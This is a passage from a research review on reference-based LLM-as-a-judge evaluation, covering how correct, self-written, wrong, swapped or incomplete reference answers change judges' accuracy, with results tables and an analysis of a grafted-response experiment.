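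Leniency does less harm in pairwise judging, because the judge has to rank the responses and cannot pass both. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that showing the two responses together can lessen the clustering. In single grading, part of the gain from a reference comes from making the judge stricter, which is one reason not to compare the size of that gain directly with a reference's effect on pairs.

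### When there are many good answers

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of a reference on two kinds of task, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it passes. A judge that passes everything scores 0.5, no better than random guessing.

On questions with a single answer, adding the reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. On news summaries, balanced accuracy barely changed, going from 0.565 to 0.552. A news article has many good summaries, and a reference summary covers only some of the article's facts. A judge that relies on the reference may penalise a true statement just because the reference leaves it out, and it can't detect a false statement about something the reference doesn't mention.

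For summaries, the judge needs the article itself. Balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795 when the judge had it. Surprisingly, giving the judge a correct reference summary alongside the article was worse than giving it the article alone, and removed 82% of the improvement in precision that the article had brought. (Precision here is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error.)

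Shi and colleagues found that references help even when a task has no single right answer, but their results on summaries are close to those of Kumar and colleagues. With the older prompts, adding a reference raised accuracy on summaries by half a point in one case and not at all in the other. Only RefEval helped noticeably, reaching 74.5% compared with 71.0% for their reference-free prompt. Their task was also easier to do by resemblance, because a judge can choose the better of two summaries by comparing them with a good example, whereas finding a particular false statement requires the facts.

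### Whether better judges gain less

Most of these experiments used judges that are now old, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the gain shrinks as models improve. Compared with their own reference-free prompt, RefEval raised Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost 0.9 points. GPT-4o gained less than a point when it judged with references it had written itself.

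Part of the reason is that GPT-4o's references offered little help to judges nearly as good as GPT-4o. When people edited the references for a deliberately difficult set of pairs, the stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, improved too.

In the experiments with human-written references, the gain does not shrink as judges get stronger. In Krumdick and colleagues' work, the reference raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.38 and that of the far weaker Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.39. On Vibe-Eval, Gemini Pro gained more from the reference than Gemini Flash did. A stronger judge needs a reference less but also makes better use of one. With the human reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.85 and Qwen only 0.56. The formal model omits this difference in how well judges use a reference, because it assumes that every judge compares answers with the key perfectly. The gain should therefore shrink only once judges can answer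 most of the questions unaided.

On some benchmarks, they now can. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models, which choose between options in a single step without writing any reasoning, along with current general-purpose models. On 350 pairs from JudgeBench, the decision models scored between 66.6% and 84.6% without a reference. With a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, they scored between 82.0% and 93.4%. The gain was smaller for the better ones:

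| Judge | Without a reference | With a GPT-5.6 reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 70.0% | 91.4% |
| d1 | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | not tested |

The two judges that reason before answering, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, did as well without a reference as the best decision models did with one. Subramanian didn't give them references, so how much references would help them is unknown, but on these pairs the gain can't exceed 6.9 points for GPT-5.6 and 5.3 for Opus 5.5.

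A reference seems to substitute for reasoning here. Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose counterpart to Kev-4B of the same size, scored 65.6% when it answered at once and 84.0% when it could reason first. The second score is statistically indistinguishable from Kev-4B's with a reference. However, reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.7 for Kev-4B.

A reference can therefore be worth having even when a strong judge would manage without it. In another of Subramanian's tests, the judge had to pick a correct response from 16 attempts at the same problem, using one GPT-5.6 reference for all 16. With it, Jev chose a correct response on 90.8% of the problems, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning (91.2%), at roughly a sixteenth of the cost.

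The gain also depends on what the judge is asked. In Subramanian's experiment, a model without a reference chose the better response, while a model with a reference only had to say whether a response's final answer agreed with it. A good judge that considers only this agreement ignores everything else it could have noticed. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, adding the reference and changing the question helped the weaker models and hurt the strongest. Kev-4B rose from 57.3% to 68.5%, while d1-ultra fell from 86.7% to 79.1% and Jev from 81.7% to 75.4%.

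Current judges also score close to the ceiling on JudgeBench, so it provides little evidence about questions they can't solve. For those questions, the formal model still predicts a large gain from a correct reference. Better reasoning also can't supply some kinds of missing information. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more on claims that were supposed to agree with a source text. Without the source, balanced accuracy ranged only from 0.565 to 0.587, so paying more for a judge made almost no difference. With the source, the lowest score was 0.775.

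## Experiments that alter the reference

Comparing a judge with and without a reference shows whether the reference helps, but not why. The judge might compare each response with the reference, or the extra text might make the judge more careful. Experimenters can distinguish between these explanations by keeping the judge, the question and the responses fixed and replacing the reference with the judge's own answer, the answer to a different question, or a deliberately wrong answer.

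### References that the judge writes itself

The easiest reference to obtain is one the judge writes itself. The judge answers the question first, and its answer is then added to the prompt as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues tested this in addition to comparing judges with and without human-written references. Under the formal model, a self-written reference should have no effect, because it is the same internal answer the judge would have used anyway.

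Using the judge's own answer as the reference changed agreement considerably. The table shows Cohen's kappa in pairwise grading, first without a reference and then with the judge's own answer.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.19 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 → 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.13 |
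| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.16 → 0.09 |

Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped a lot when that answer was right, even though the judge could produce it alone. For Phi 4, it helped as much as a human-written reference. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that judges often fail to use what they can work out, and putting the answer in the prompt seems to make them use it.

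When the judge's own answer was wrong, all five judges did worse than with no reference, though each drop is too small to be reliable on its own (GPT-4o's two figures have margins of error of 0.15 and 0.17). With a human-written reference, GPT-4o reached 0.80 on the same questions.

Over all pairs, GPT-4o had a higher kappa with its own references than with none, so a developer who checked only the overall kappa would think the method worked. But the references made its judging worse on the questions it couldn't answer, which are the ones where it most needs help.

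Self-written references also made judges more lenient towards their own responses. A model that makes a mistake in its response may well make the same mistake in its reference, and the two will then match.

### Wrong and irrelevant references

Krumdick and colleagues also tested wrong and random references. To make the wrong ones, people changed the final answer in the human-written references but kept the style. The random ones were references for different questions. The comparison below covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that it can include GPT-4o's answers after people had checked them.

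| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.08. The difference between the human-written and the checked references is not statistically significant, and a random reference did about as well as none. The benefit therefore comes from the reference being correct, not from who wrote it or from the added text. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check a model's answers instead of writing references from scratch. This is less work, but the checkers still have to be able to tell whether an answer is right.

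Irrelevant material sometimes makes a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to list the errors in answers that a system had based on retrieved passages. The judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer when given the right passages, 12.4 when given none, and 20.9 when given passages from a different question. This is probably because the judge was looking for unsupported statements, and the irrelevant passages didn't support any of the statements in the answers.

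Judges did far worse with a wrong reference than with none. They passed few incorrect responses but also rejected most of the correct ones. A judge that always followed a wrong reference would reject nearly every response, because neither the right answers nor most of the wrong ones would match it. Its kappa would be about 0. The observed kappa of 0.21 suggests that the judges mostly but not always followed the reference.

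Most of the exceptions were plain errors, but in several cases GPT-4o detected that the reference was wrong. In one, the edited reference confused annuities, which are insurance products, with individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed the correct response, even though its prompt stated that the reference is always correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw this only with GPT-4o.

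More recent judges also defer to false references. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. Official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers, and deliberately false solutions moved them further away. However, the false solutions did not disturb the ranking, and answers that people had marked higher still tended to get higher marks from the models.

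Pairwise judging needs only the order of the answers, but this ranking compares answers to different questions, because each question had a single answer. It doesn't show that a judge given a false solution would pick the better of two answers to the same question.

### What a faulty answer key costs

References can also be wrong by accident. GPT-4 wrote 40 references for MT-Bench, and 15 of them were faulty. The official answers to 16 of the 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam were also faulty.

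A small extension of the pairwise model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that a share *e* of the keys is wrong. Each pair has one right and one wrong response, and the judge picks whichever matches the key, or tosses a coin if neither does. With a correct key, it is always right. With a wrong key, the wrong response matches with probability *m* and wins, and otherwise the coin decides. This gives:

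verdict accuracy = 1 − e(1 + m) / 2

If 16% of keys are wrong, accuracy is 92% when wrong responses never match the wrong keys. Matches are more likely when a model wrote the key, because models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answer a four-option question wrongly, they choose the same answer 60% of the time. At that rate (*m* = 0.6), accuracy falls to 87%.

If all 15 faulty MT-Bench references had a wrong final answer, accuracy would be 81% for *m* = 0 and 70% for *m* = 0.6. In the formal model, an unaided judge that solves 60% of free-text questions has an accuracy of 80%. References with that many errors may therefore be no better than having no references.

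Experimenters won't see this loss of accuracy if they take their labels from the same answer key they give the judge. The judge then agrees with the label even where both are wrong, and its measured accuracy stays at 100%. Someone has to recheck the key to find the problem.

### Swapped answers that judges refuse to accept

In the experiments so far, judges followed bad references too readily. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report that judges can also fail to follow a reference readily enough. The researchers replaced the correct answer to a short factual question with a wrong one and tested whether judges would grade by the new answer.

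One of their questions asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap replaces him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. A random swap takes a person from elsewhere in the dataset, in this case Joyce John II. The researchers also generated a response to go with each reference, which gives four pairings:

| Reference | Response names | Verdict that follows the reference |
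|---|---|---|
| Gianluigi Buffon | Gianluigi Buffon | Correct |
| Gianluigi Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Gianluigi Buffon | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct |

Lee and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with whichever reference the judge received, true or false. Krumdick and colleagues instead counted following a wrong reference as a mistake. When GPT-4o overruled the reference with the mix-up about annuities, Krumdick and colleagues counted its verdict as right, but Lee and colleagues would have counted it as wrong. Lee and colleagues defend their rule by noting that correct answers can change over time and differ between regions, and that some datasets contain counterfactual answers on purpose. In such cases, they argue, the reference should override what the judge learned in training.

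The experiment covered 13 judges and four sets of questions. Accuracy fell most on SciQ, a set of science questions. With random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, with GPT-4o falling from 99.1% to 77.1%.

The separate pairings show that GPT-4o was not guessing, even though its accuracy was near 50%. The table gives the SciQ results when the judge had a randomly swapped reference. A judge that followed the reference would score 100% in both columns.

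| Judge | Rejects the original answer | Accepts the answer that matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking version | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o rejected almost every answer. It accepted the original answer only 14.5% of the time, so it was not simply ignoring the reference and grading from its own knowledge. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to grading from its own knowledge. It accepted the original answer 58% of the time and rejected the answer that matched the altered reference 70% of the time.

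Across the 13 judges, larger models were not reliably better at following a swapped reference, and in some families they were worse.

### Why better prompts did not solve the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. For each change, the table shows by how many percentage points the swap lowered accuracy on SciQ.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
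| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The second prompt warned GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it not to override the reference. This narrowed the gap to 34 points, so misunderstanding the task can explain only part of the failure.

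Reasoning before the verdict reduced the damage from plausible swaps but increased the damage from random swaps on SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. GPT-4o had appealed to its own knowledge in all 50. One swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and rejected the response that matched the reference. Reasoning gives the model a chance to recall the true answer, and an absurd reference makes the conflict with that answer easy to notice.

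Models trained to reason were more likely to accept answers that matched the swapped reference. The ordinary version of Qwen3 30B accepted only 15% of these answers, while the thinking version accepted 94%. Most of the thinking version's remaining errors came from accepting the original answer as well. The smaller thinking model did this far more often, accepting the original answer 76% of the time and the matching one 93% of the time, as if an answer only had to agree with either the model's own knowledge or the reference. GPT-5 made few errors of either kind. The two versions of Qwen3 30B also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reasoning itself.

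### References that leave something out

A reference can mislead a judge even when it contains nothing false. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary along with the news article, its precision fell because it raised more false alarms. With the article alone, the judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences in the summaries it was checking. With both, it flagged 70%, close to the 85% it flagged with the reference summary alone. Adding the reference summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618.

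The article was in the prompt throughout, and it supported the sentences that the judge flagged. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on comparing the two short summaries because this is easier than searching the article for the relevant passage, but they did not test this explanation separately. The result was stable across two repeat runs (0.619 and 0.627), but it comes from one judge and one dataset.

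Short answers have the same problem when the reference omits a valid alternative. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references produced 66 verdicts that were too strict and only 5 that were too lenient. Most of the overly strict verdicts occurred where the references were incomplete. The study also examined 26 answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong but human annotators judged factually correct. These answers received mean scores between 0.29 and 0.34 from judges with only the references, and between 0.65 and 0.78 from judges with retrieved facts.

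A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong. For a pairwise judge, the reference is most useful when exactly one response matches it. If neither matches, one may still be right.

### Correct values with nothing to match

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the actions of AI agents. To book a rental car, an agent calls a software function and fills in values such as a vehicle ID, and the judge decides whether each value is right. In one example, the correct ID came from an earlier search result, but the judge's prompt included only the first 1,000 characters of that result, which left out the ID. All four judges tested on this example rejected the ID.

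To measure how common this is, they set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. They then compared how often it accepted correct values that appeared in the part of the conversation it could see and correct values that did not. On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, all seven judges accepted the values that did not appear there less often, by 23 to 36 percentage points.

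Missing information is only part of the cause. On a third benchmark, where the judge had all the information, some of the correct values were defaults, which are stated in the function's description and apply when the user doesn't mention the setting. Judges accepted defaults 14 to 51 points less often than values from the conversation, although defaults were right about as often (77% compared with 75%).

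A controlled test compared four judges' performance with the right value visible and with it hidden. Each of the 257 cases used a list of eight entries, one with the right value and seven with wrong ones. The right entry came either second, where the judge could see it, or last, beyond the cut-off. One of the wrong entries was visible in both versions. The AUC was at least 0.92 for all four judges when the right entry was visible, but fell to between 0.40 and 0.49 when it was hidden. When the hidden right value was compared only with the visible wrong one, the AUC was between 0.27 and 0.40, well below chance, so the judges tended to score the wrong value higher.

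Ma, Wang and colleagues then supplied the missing reference by having a separate model read the full history and write down what each value should be, without seeing the agent's proposal. These references improved all four judges on all three benchmarks and raised the AUC in the hidden-entry test to at least 0.98. When the separate model was shown a wrong proposal, its references agreed with that proposal up to six times as often. References that the judges wrote from their own shortened prompts helped much less, adding at most 0.03 to the AUC.

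In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks, where the wrong values were real mistakes by models, judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. Acceptance fell by 11 to 54 points even among the correct values that judges had accepted without a reference.

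Results differed on the third benchmark, where the researchers had created the wrong values by rule and judges seldom accepted them even without a reference. After the swap, acceptance of the wrong values rose by at most 20 points, but acceptance of the correct values fell by 26 to 73 points for three of the four judges. Like GPT-4o on SciQ, these three judges tended to reject the answer that contradicted the reference without accepting the one that matched it.

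### When the judge has a firm belief of its own

Judges followed altered references when checking an agent's values, such as vehicle IDs, but many did not follow swapped references on science questions. One explanation is that a judge follows the reference unless it would strongly favour a different answer without one. School science facts appear many times in a model's training data, but that data could not show which vehicle ID is correct.

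Results from Lee and colleagues support this. Swaps did more damage on questions about facts that never change than on questions about fast-changing facts, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. They also did more damage when the swapped-in name was famous. A model has learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but may have learned nothing that rules out an obscure name.

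In another test, they took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap in how well judges followed the two references almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with their beliefs. But the judges followed the original reference about equally well even though it contradicted their answers, so disagreement alone can't explain why judges refuse to follow a reference. The models had mostly got these questions wrong, so they may have been unsure of their answers, which would fit the idea that judges resist a reference only when it contradicts a firm belief. Some of the disagreements were also slight, such as "secularism" instead of "separationism".

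Kumar and colleagues had a judge spot false answers without any source material. It wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. The question may have led the judge to form its own answer and use it as a reference, rejecting whatever differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Krumdick and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that beliefs protect a judge from a bad reference. With wrong references, kappa was 0.22 on questions the judge could answer and 0.24 on questions it had got wrong, so there was no sign of protection. This may be because a model can recall a science fact at once but has to calculate a lease expense, and doing so once may not give it a belief firm enough to hold against a wrong reference. None of these experiments directly compares recalled and calculated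 answers.

Firm beliefs also cannot explain the differences between judges. GPT-5 presumably knows school science at least as well as GPT-4o, yet it followed the swapped references almost perfectly. How a model is trained to treat instructions must matter too. Following the reference is right when it is more up to date than the model, but it would lead GPT-5 to reject correct answers when the reference is wrong, as the newer models did when given false physics solutions.

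The results for GPT-4o suggest a more exact version of the explanation, in which the judge accepts a response only if it matches the reference and doesn't contradict the judge's firm knowledge. This would explain why so many of the errors are rejections, whether the reference is wrong, incomplete or swapped. It would also explain why the judge accepts wrong values when the reference supports them and it has no knowledge of its own. But the smaller Qwen3 thinking model usually accepted an answer that met either condition.

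A pairwise judge can't reject both responses unless it is allowed to declare a tie. If GPT-4o were given the swapped reference and asked to choose between Buffon and Joyce John II, it would have to pick an answer it usually rejects when grading each one alone. Lee and colleagues graded every response separately, so their results don't show whether the model would follow the reference or its own knowledge in a pairwise comparison.

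## An experiment with grafted responses: sound reasoning joined to a wrong answer

None of the pairwise experiments so far separates the quality of a response's reasoning from the correctness of its final answer. Sutawika and colleagues separated the two by recombining responses, so that sound reasoning could end in a wrong answer and flawed reasoning in a right one. Early in training, their multilingual model answered only 21.7% of their benchmark questions correctly, so their judge would often have to rank two failed attempts. Two independent attempts at that rate would both be wrong about 61% of the time.

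The paper came out in January 2026, and a later version appeared at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. The results of this experiment are the same in both.

### Making the pairs

The responses came from Qwen2.5-7B, which Sutawika and colleagues had fine-tuned on solutions to competition mathematics problems, translated from English into 18 languages. They sorted the responses into two groups by final answer, counting the reasoning as sound if the answer was right and flawed if it was wrong. Then they joined reasoning from one group to answers from the other.

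For the counting problem, whose correct answer is 47, this procedure would turn two original responses into four:

| | States the answer 47 | States the answer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | Original | Grafted |
| Flawed reasoning: 33 + 20 = 53 | Grafted | Original |

Both judges were GPT-4o-mini, and each discussed the two responses in writing before choosing one. The privileged judge also received a reference solution in English and had to pick the response closest to it in meaning. The reference-free judge received no solution. The table shows how often each judge chose the response with the sound reasoning.

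| Pair | Reference-free | Privileged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer against flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 76.42% | 85.77% | +9.35 |
| Both answers right, only the reasoning differs | 81.08% | 77.16% | −3.92 |
| Both answers wrong, only the reasoning differs | 46.53% | 59.90% | +13.37 |

The first row involves no grafting, so the response with sound reasoning also has the right answer, and a program that compared final answers with the key would score 100%. The privileged judge was given the whole solution and still chose the wrong response in about one pair in seven.

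When both answers were right, the reference made the judge less accurate. In the January version, Sutawika and colleagues discuss the other two rows but not this one.

The reference helped most when both answers were wrong, raising the judge's accuracy from slightly below chance to 60%. This supports only a weak version of the claim in the paper's abstract that the privileged judge can tell which response is better even when none is completely correct. Such a judge could still be useful in training, which averages over many verdicts, but a single verdict deserves little trust.

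The formal model predicts 50% for the last two rows, because a judge that compares only final answers cannot tell the two responses apart. The reference-free judge scores 81% on pairs with two right answers, which shows that its verdicts depend on more than the final answer.

The first and third rows differ only in the sound response's final answer, which changes from right to wrong. The reference-free judge did 30 percentage points worse on the third row and the privileged judge 26 points worse, so both relied heavily on the final answer.

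### One pair with and without the reference

An invented example shows how the judges could reach these verdicts. In response A, the working counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 multiples of both, and gets 47, but the last line gives the final answer as 53. In response B, the working adds 33 and 20 to get 53, and the last line also gives 53.

A reference-free judge isn't given the correct answer, 47. If it solves the problem correctly, it may detect that A's working is right and only the last line is wrong. If it misses the overlap, as B does, it will agree with B. Even a judge that doesn't assess the mathematics can detect that A's last line contradicts its working while B's is consistent with its own, which makes B look more careful.

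A privileged judge that compares steps with the reference solution should choose A, because A differs from it only in the last line. But the contradiction in A could still lead the judge to reject it.

Now suppose that both responses end with 47. A's working leads to 47, but B's leads to 53. The reference-free judge can reject B because its working contradicts its answer, without knowing which result is right. The privileged judge can do the same, but it also has a reference that matches B's final answer, which may make it more likely to accept B.

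### A judge that rewards consistency

The example suggests an explanation for the last two rows, though the paper does not offer it. A reference-free judge may favour responses whose reasoning agrees with their stated answer. This would help the judge when both answers are right, because the response with flawed reasoning is then the grafted one, and its reasoning contradicts its answer. It would mislead the judge when both answers are wrong, because the grafted response is then the one with sound reasoning.

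One detail in the table supports this. The reference-free judge rejected the flawed reasoning 76% of the time when it came with its own wrong answer, but 81% of the time when it came with the right one. That increase would be odd unless the judge penalised the mismatch between reasoning and answer. The privileged judge's accuracy fell from 86% to 77%, as expected if it gave credit for an answer that matched the reference.

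A simple model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that the judge decides a share *s* of the pairs by the soundness of the reasoning and a share *t* by consistency, and tosses a coin for the rest. Consistency helps when both answers are right and hurts when both are wrong, so:

accuracy when both answers are right = ½(1 + s + t)

accuracy when both answers are wrong = ½(1 + s − t)

Solving these for each judge gives:

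| Judge | Decided by soundness (s) | Decided by consistency (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-free | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Privileged | 0.37 | 0.17 |

On this reading, the reference halves the influence of consistency and makes the judge only somewhat better at recognising sound reasoning. When both answers are wrong, accuracy rises by 13 points, about 9 from the weaker influence of consistency and less than 5 from better recognition. When both are right, the weaker influence of consistency lowers accuracy by more than better recognition raises it, for a net loss of 4 points. Averaging the two rows cancels the effect of consistency and gives a rise in accuracy from 63.8% to 68.5%.

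The model has two unknowns for each judge and is fitted to two results, so it always fits exactly, and the fit is no evidence that the model is right. It also assumes that a contradiction matters equally in both kinds of pair.

Experiments on other judges indirectly support the explanation. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges decide, without a reference, whether answers to factual questions were correct. On one set of questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B, a small judge, accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can mislead a judge because it often stays coherent after an early mistake. In the counting example, everything after the forgotten overlap likewise follows correctly.

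They then disrupted the reasoning by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With these sentences at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the same answers, down from 48.6%. With them at the end, it accepted 39.2%. Judges therefore treat coherence as a sign that the answer is right. The weaker effect at the end fits this explanation less well, because a grafted response goes wrong in its last line, although a contradiction there is a more serious fault than an irrelevant fact.

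Reward models, which are trained to score responses numerically, also respond to consistency. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score solutions to mathematics problems after changing the input. Deleting the question changed the scores relatively little. Replacing its numbers so that they no longer matched those in the solution changed the scores more, especially for school mathematics.

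In another test, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Its picks averaged 66.5% accuracy when it saw the question and 66.1% when it didn't, so it must have relied mostly on the solutions. However, accuracy without any picking was 64.4%, so even a reward model that had stopped working would have lowered accuracy by only about two points. Reward models also learn their scoring from labelled examples, whereas GPT-4o-mini was following a prompt.

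### How to test the explanation

The most direct test would give both responses the same unrelated wrong answer. If A and B both ended with "50", each would contradict its own working, so neither would be more consistent than the other. The simple model predicts that the reference-free judge would then choose the sound reasoning about 64% of the time. If accuracy stayed near 47%, the explanation would be wrong.

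Experimenters could also delete the stated answers and use the judge's accuracy on the remaining text as a baseline. Consistency should raise accuracy above the baseline when both responses state the right answer, and lower it when both state the wrong one. If wrong answers merely confused the judge, accuracy would fall for the pairs with wrong answers but wouldn't rise for the pairs with right answers.

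*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) contains a prompt that could be adapted for this experiment. The judge is given a multiple-choice question and a student's full reasoning, but not the final answer. It first solves the problem, then assesses whether the reasoning is accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A program deletes the answer letter from each response, but it can miss a letter given earlier in the response. In the counting problem, deleting the last line would still leave "= 47" or "= 53" in the working. That is acceptable for measuring the effect of the stated answer, but a judge with a reference key could still compare the remaining number with it.

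An easier check is to read the discussion GPT-4o-mini writes before each choice. If the explanation is right, many of the discussions preceding wrong verdicts on pairs with two wrong answers should criticise the sound response for contradicting itself. This check could support the explanation but not settle it, because a judge's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

### Agreement with the reference

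A privileged judge can also check whether a response's final answer matches the reference. Yeadon and colleagues measured how strongly this affects single grading, using the physics solutions from their study of Humanity's Last Exam. They left each response unchanged and altered the judge's reference answer, whereas grafting changes the answer inside the response.

The experiment began with 82 solutions that contained a mistake and ended in a wrong answer. Seven judges graded each one with the true answer as the reference, and then with the solution's own wrong answer presented as correct. With the wrong reference, the share of solutions in which the judges reported an error was 66 percentage points lower than with the true one (95% interval 60 to 71), and 39 points lower than with no reference.

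The false key even led judges to accept solutions in which they had already found a mistake. In 177 cases, a judge without a key had identified the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong. Judges passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the matching false answer.

The reverse swap used 50 solutions with no known mistakes. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the judges a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same question, the share of solutions in which the judges reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. The judges rarely said only that the conclusion disagreed with the key. When they rejected a solution that they had passed with the true answer, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning 83% of the time. A judge can therefore blame a specific step even when it is reacting mainly to the final answer.

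This could explain why the reference hurt GPT-4o-mini when both answers were right. The flawed response's final answer matched the reference, and a match makes judges less inclined to look for errors. In the physics experiment, too, giving judges the true answer did not help them find errors in responses that ended in the right answer. The share of these errors they found fell by 8 points, although the interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3.

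Stronger judges were just as vulnerable to a false key. When given the matching false answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported errors in 27% of the flawed solutions, down from 84% without a key, and Claude Fable 5 reported them in 19%, down from 83%. The problem is therefore probably not limited to GPT-4o-mini. But these judges graded one response at a time, and a judge comparing two responses with equally good final answers may check the steps more carefully.

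### What counted as sound reasoning

Sutawika and colleagues labelled reasoning as sound if its original answer was right, without checking the steps, so the lucky rounding that gives 47 would count as sound. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-70B answered a competition problem correctly without any intermediate calculation. In another, the model got the right answer after assuming three values of a function without justifying them.

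The number of "sound" responses like this is unknown. In the physics study, most of the false steps behind right answers had little to do with the conclusion, and only two of the 154 solutions with right answers lacked a valid argument. But those solutions came from some of the strongest models of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model solving competition problems in Swahili may reach right answers by luck more often.

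The label for flawed reasoning has a more awkward problem, because it can include sound reasoning. If a model reasons correctly until it writes "53 − 6 = 46", its answer is wrong, so its reasoning would go into the flawed group. The experiment is meant to test whether a judge recognises good reasoning behind a wrong answer, but its sorting method counts naturally occurring examples of such reasoning as bad. Some of its pairs may therefore compare two sound arguments.

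Pairs without a real difference pull accuracy towards 50%. If they made up a fifth of the pairs with two wrong answers, the privileged judge's 59.90% would correspond to about 62% on the rest. Labelling errors could therefore make a judge look less skilled than it is. They are a poor explanation for the reference-free judge's 46.53%, because a judge with some skill would stay above 50% unless most of the labels were reversed.

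Grafted responses are also unusual because the final answer contradicts the working, as if someone had derived 47 and copied down another number. When a model slips in its last calculation, it normally states the result it has just calculated, so its answer agrees with its working. If contradictions make judges less accurate, the reference-free judge should do better on ordinary slips than its 46.53% suggests, and a reference would add less. The 13-point gain could therefore overstate how much a reference helps with models' real failed attempts.

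### Two prompts and one judge

The two judges also had different instructions. The privileged judge had to pick the response closest to the solution, while the reference-free judge had to pick the preferable response. The difference in their accuracy therefore combines the effects of the reference and the instructions.

The wording of the prompt alone could produce part of the pattern. A judge asked to choose the preferable response may reasonably count clarity and consistency, and so mark down a response that contradicts itself, while a judge asked for the response closest to a solution has more reason to go through the steps. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, changing the prompt's wording raised the benefit of a reference from about two points to more than five.

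The reference-free prompt also refers to a solution that it doesn't include. GPT-4o-mini might ignore this, or it might mistake one of the two responses for the missing solution. Either way, the prompt is a poor baseline, and that mistake would tend to make the reference look more useful than it is.

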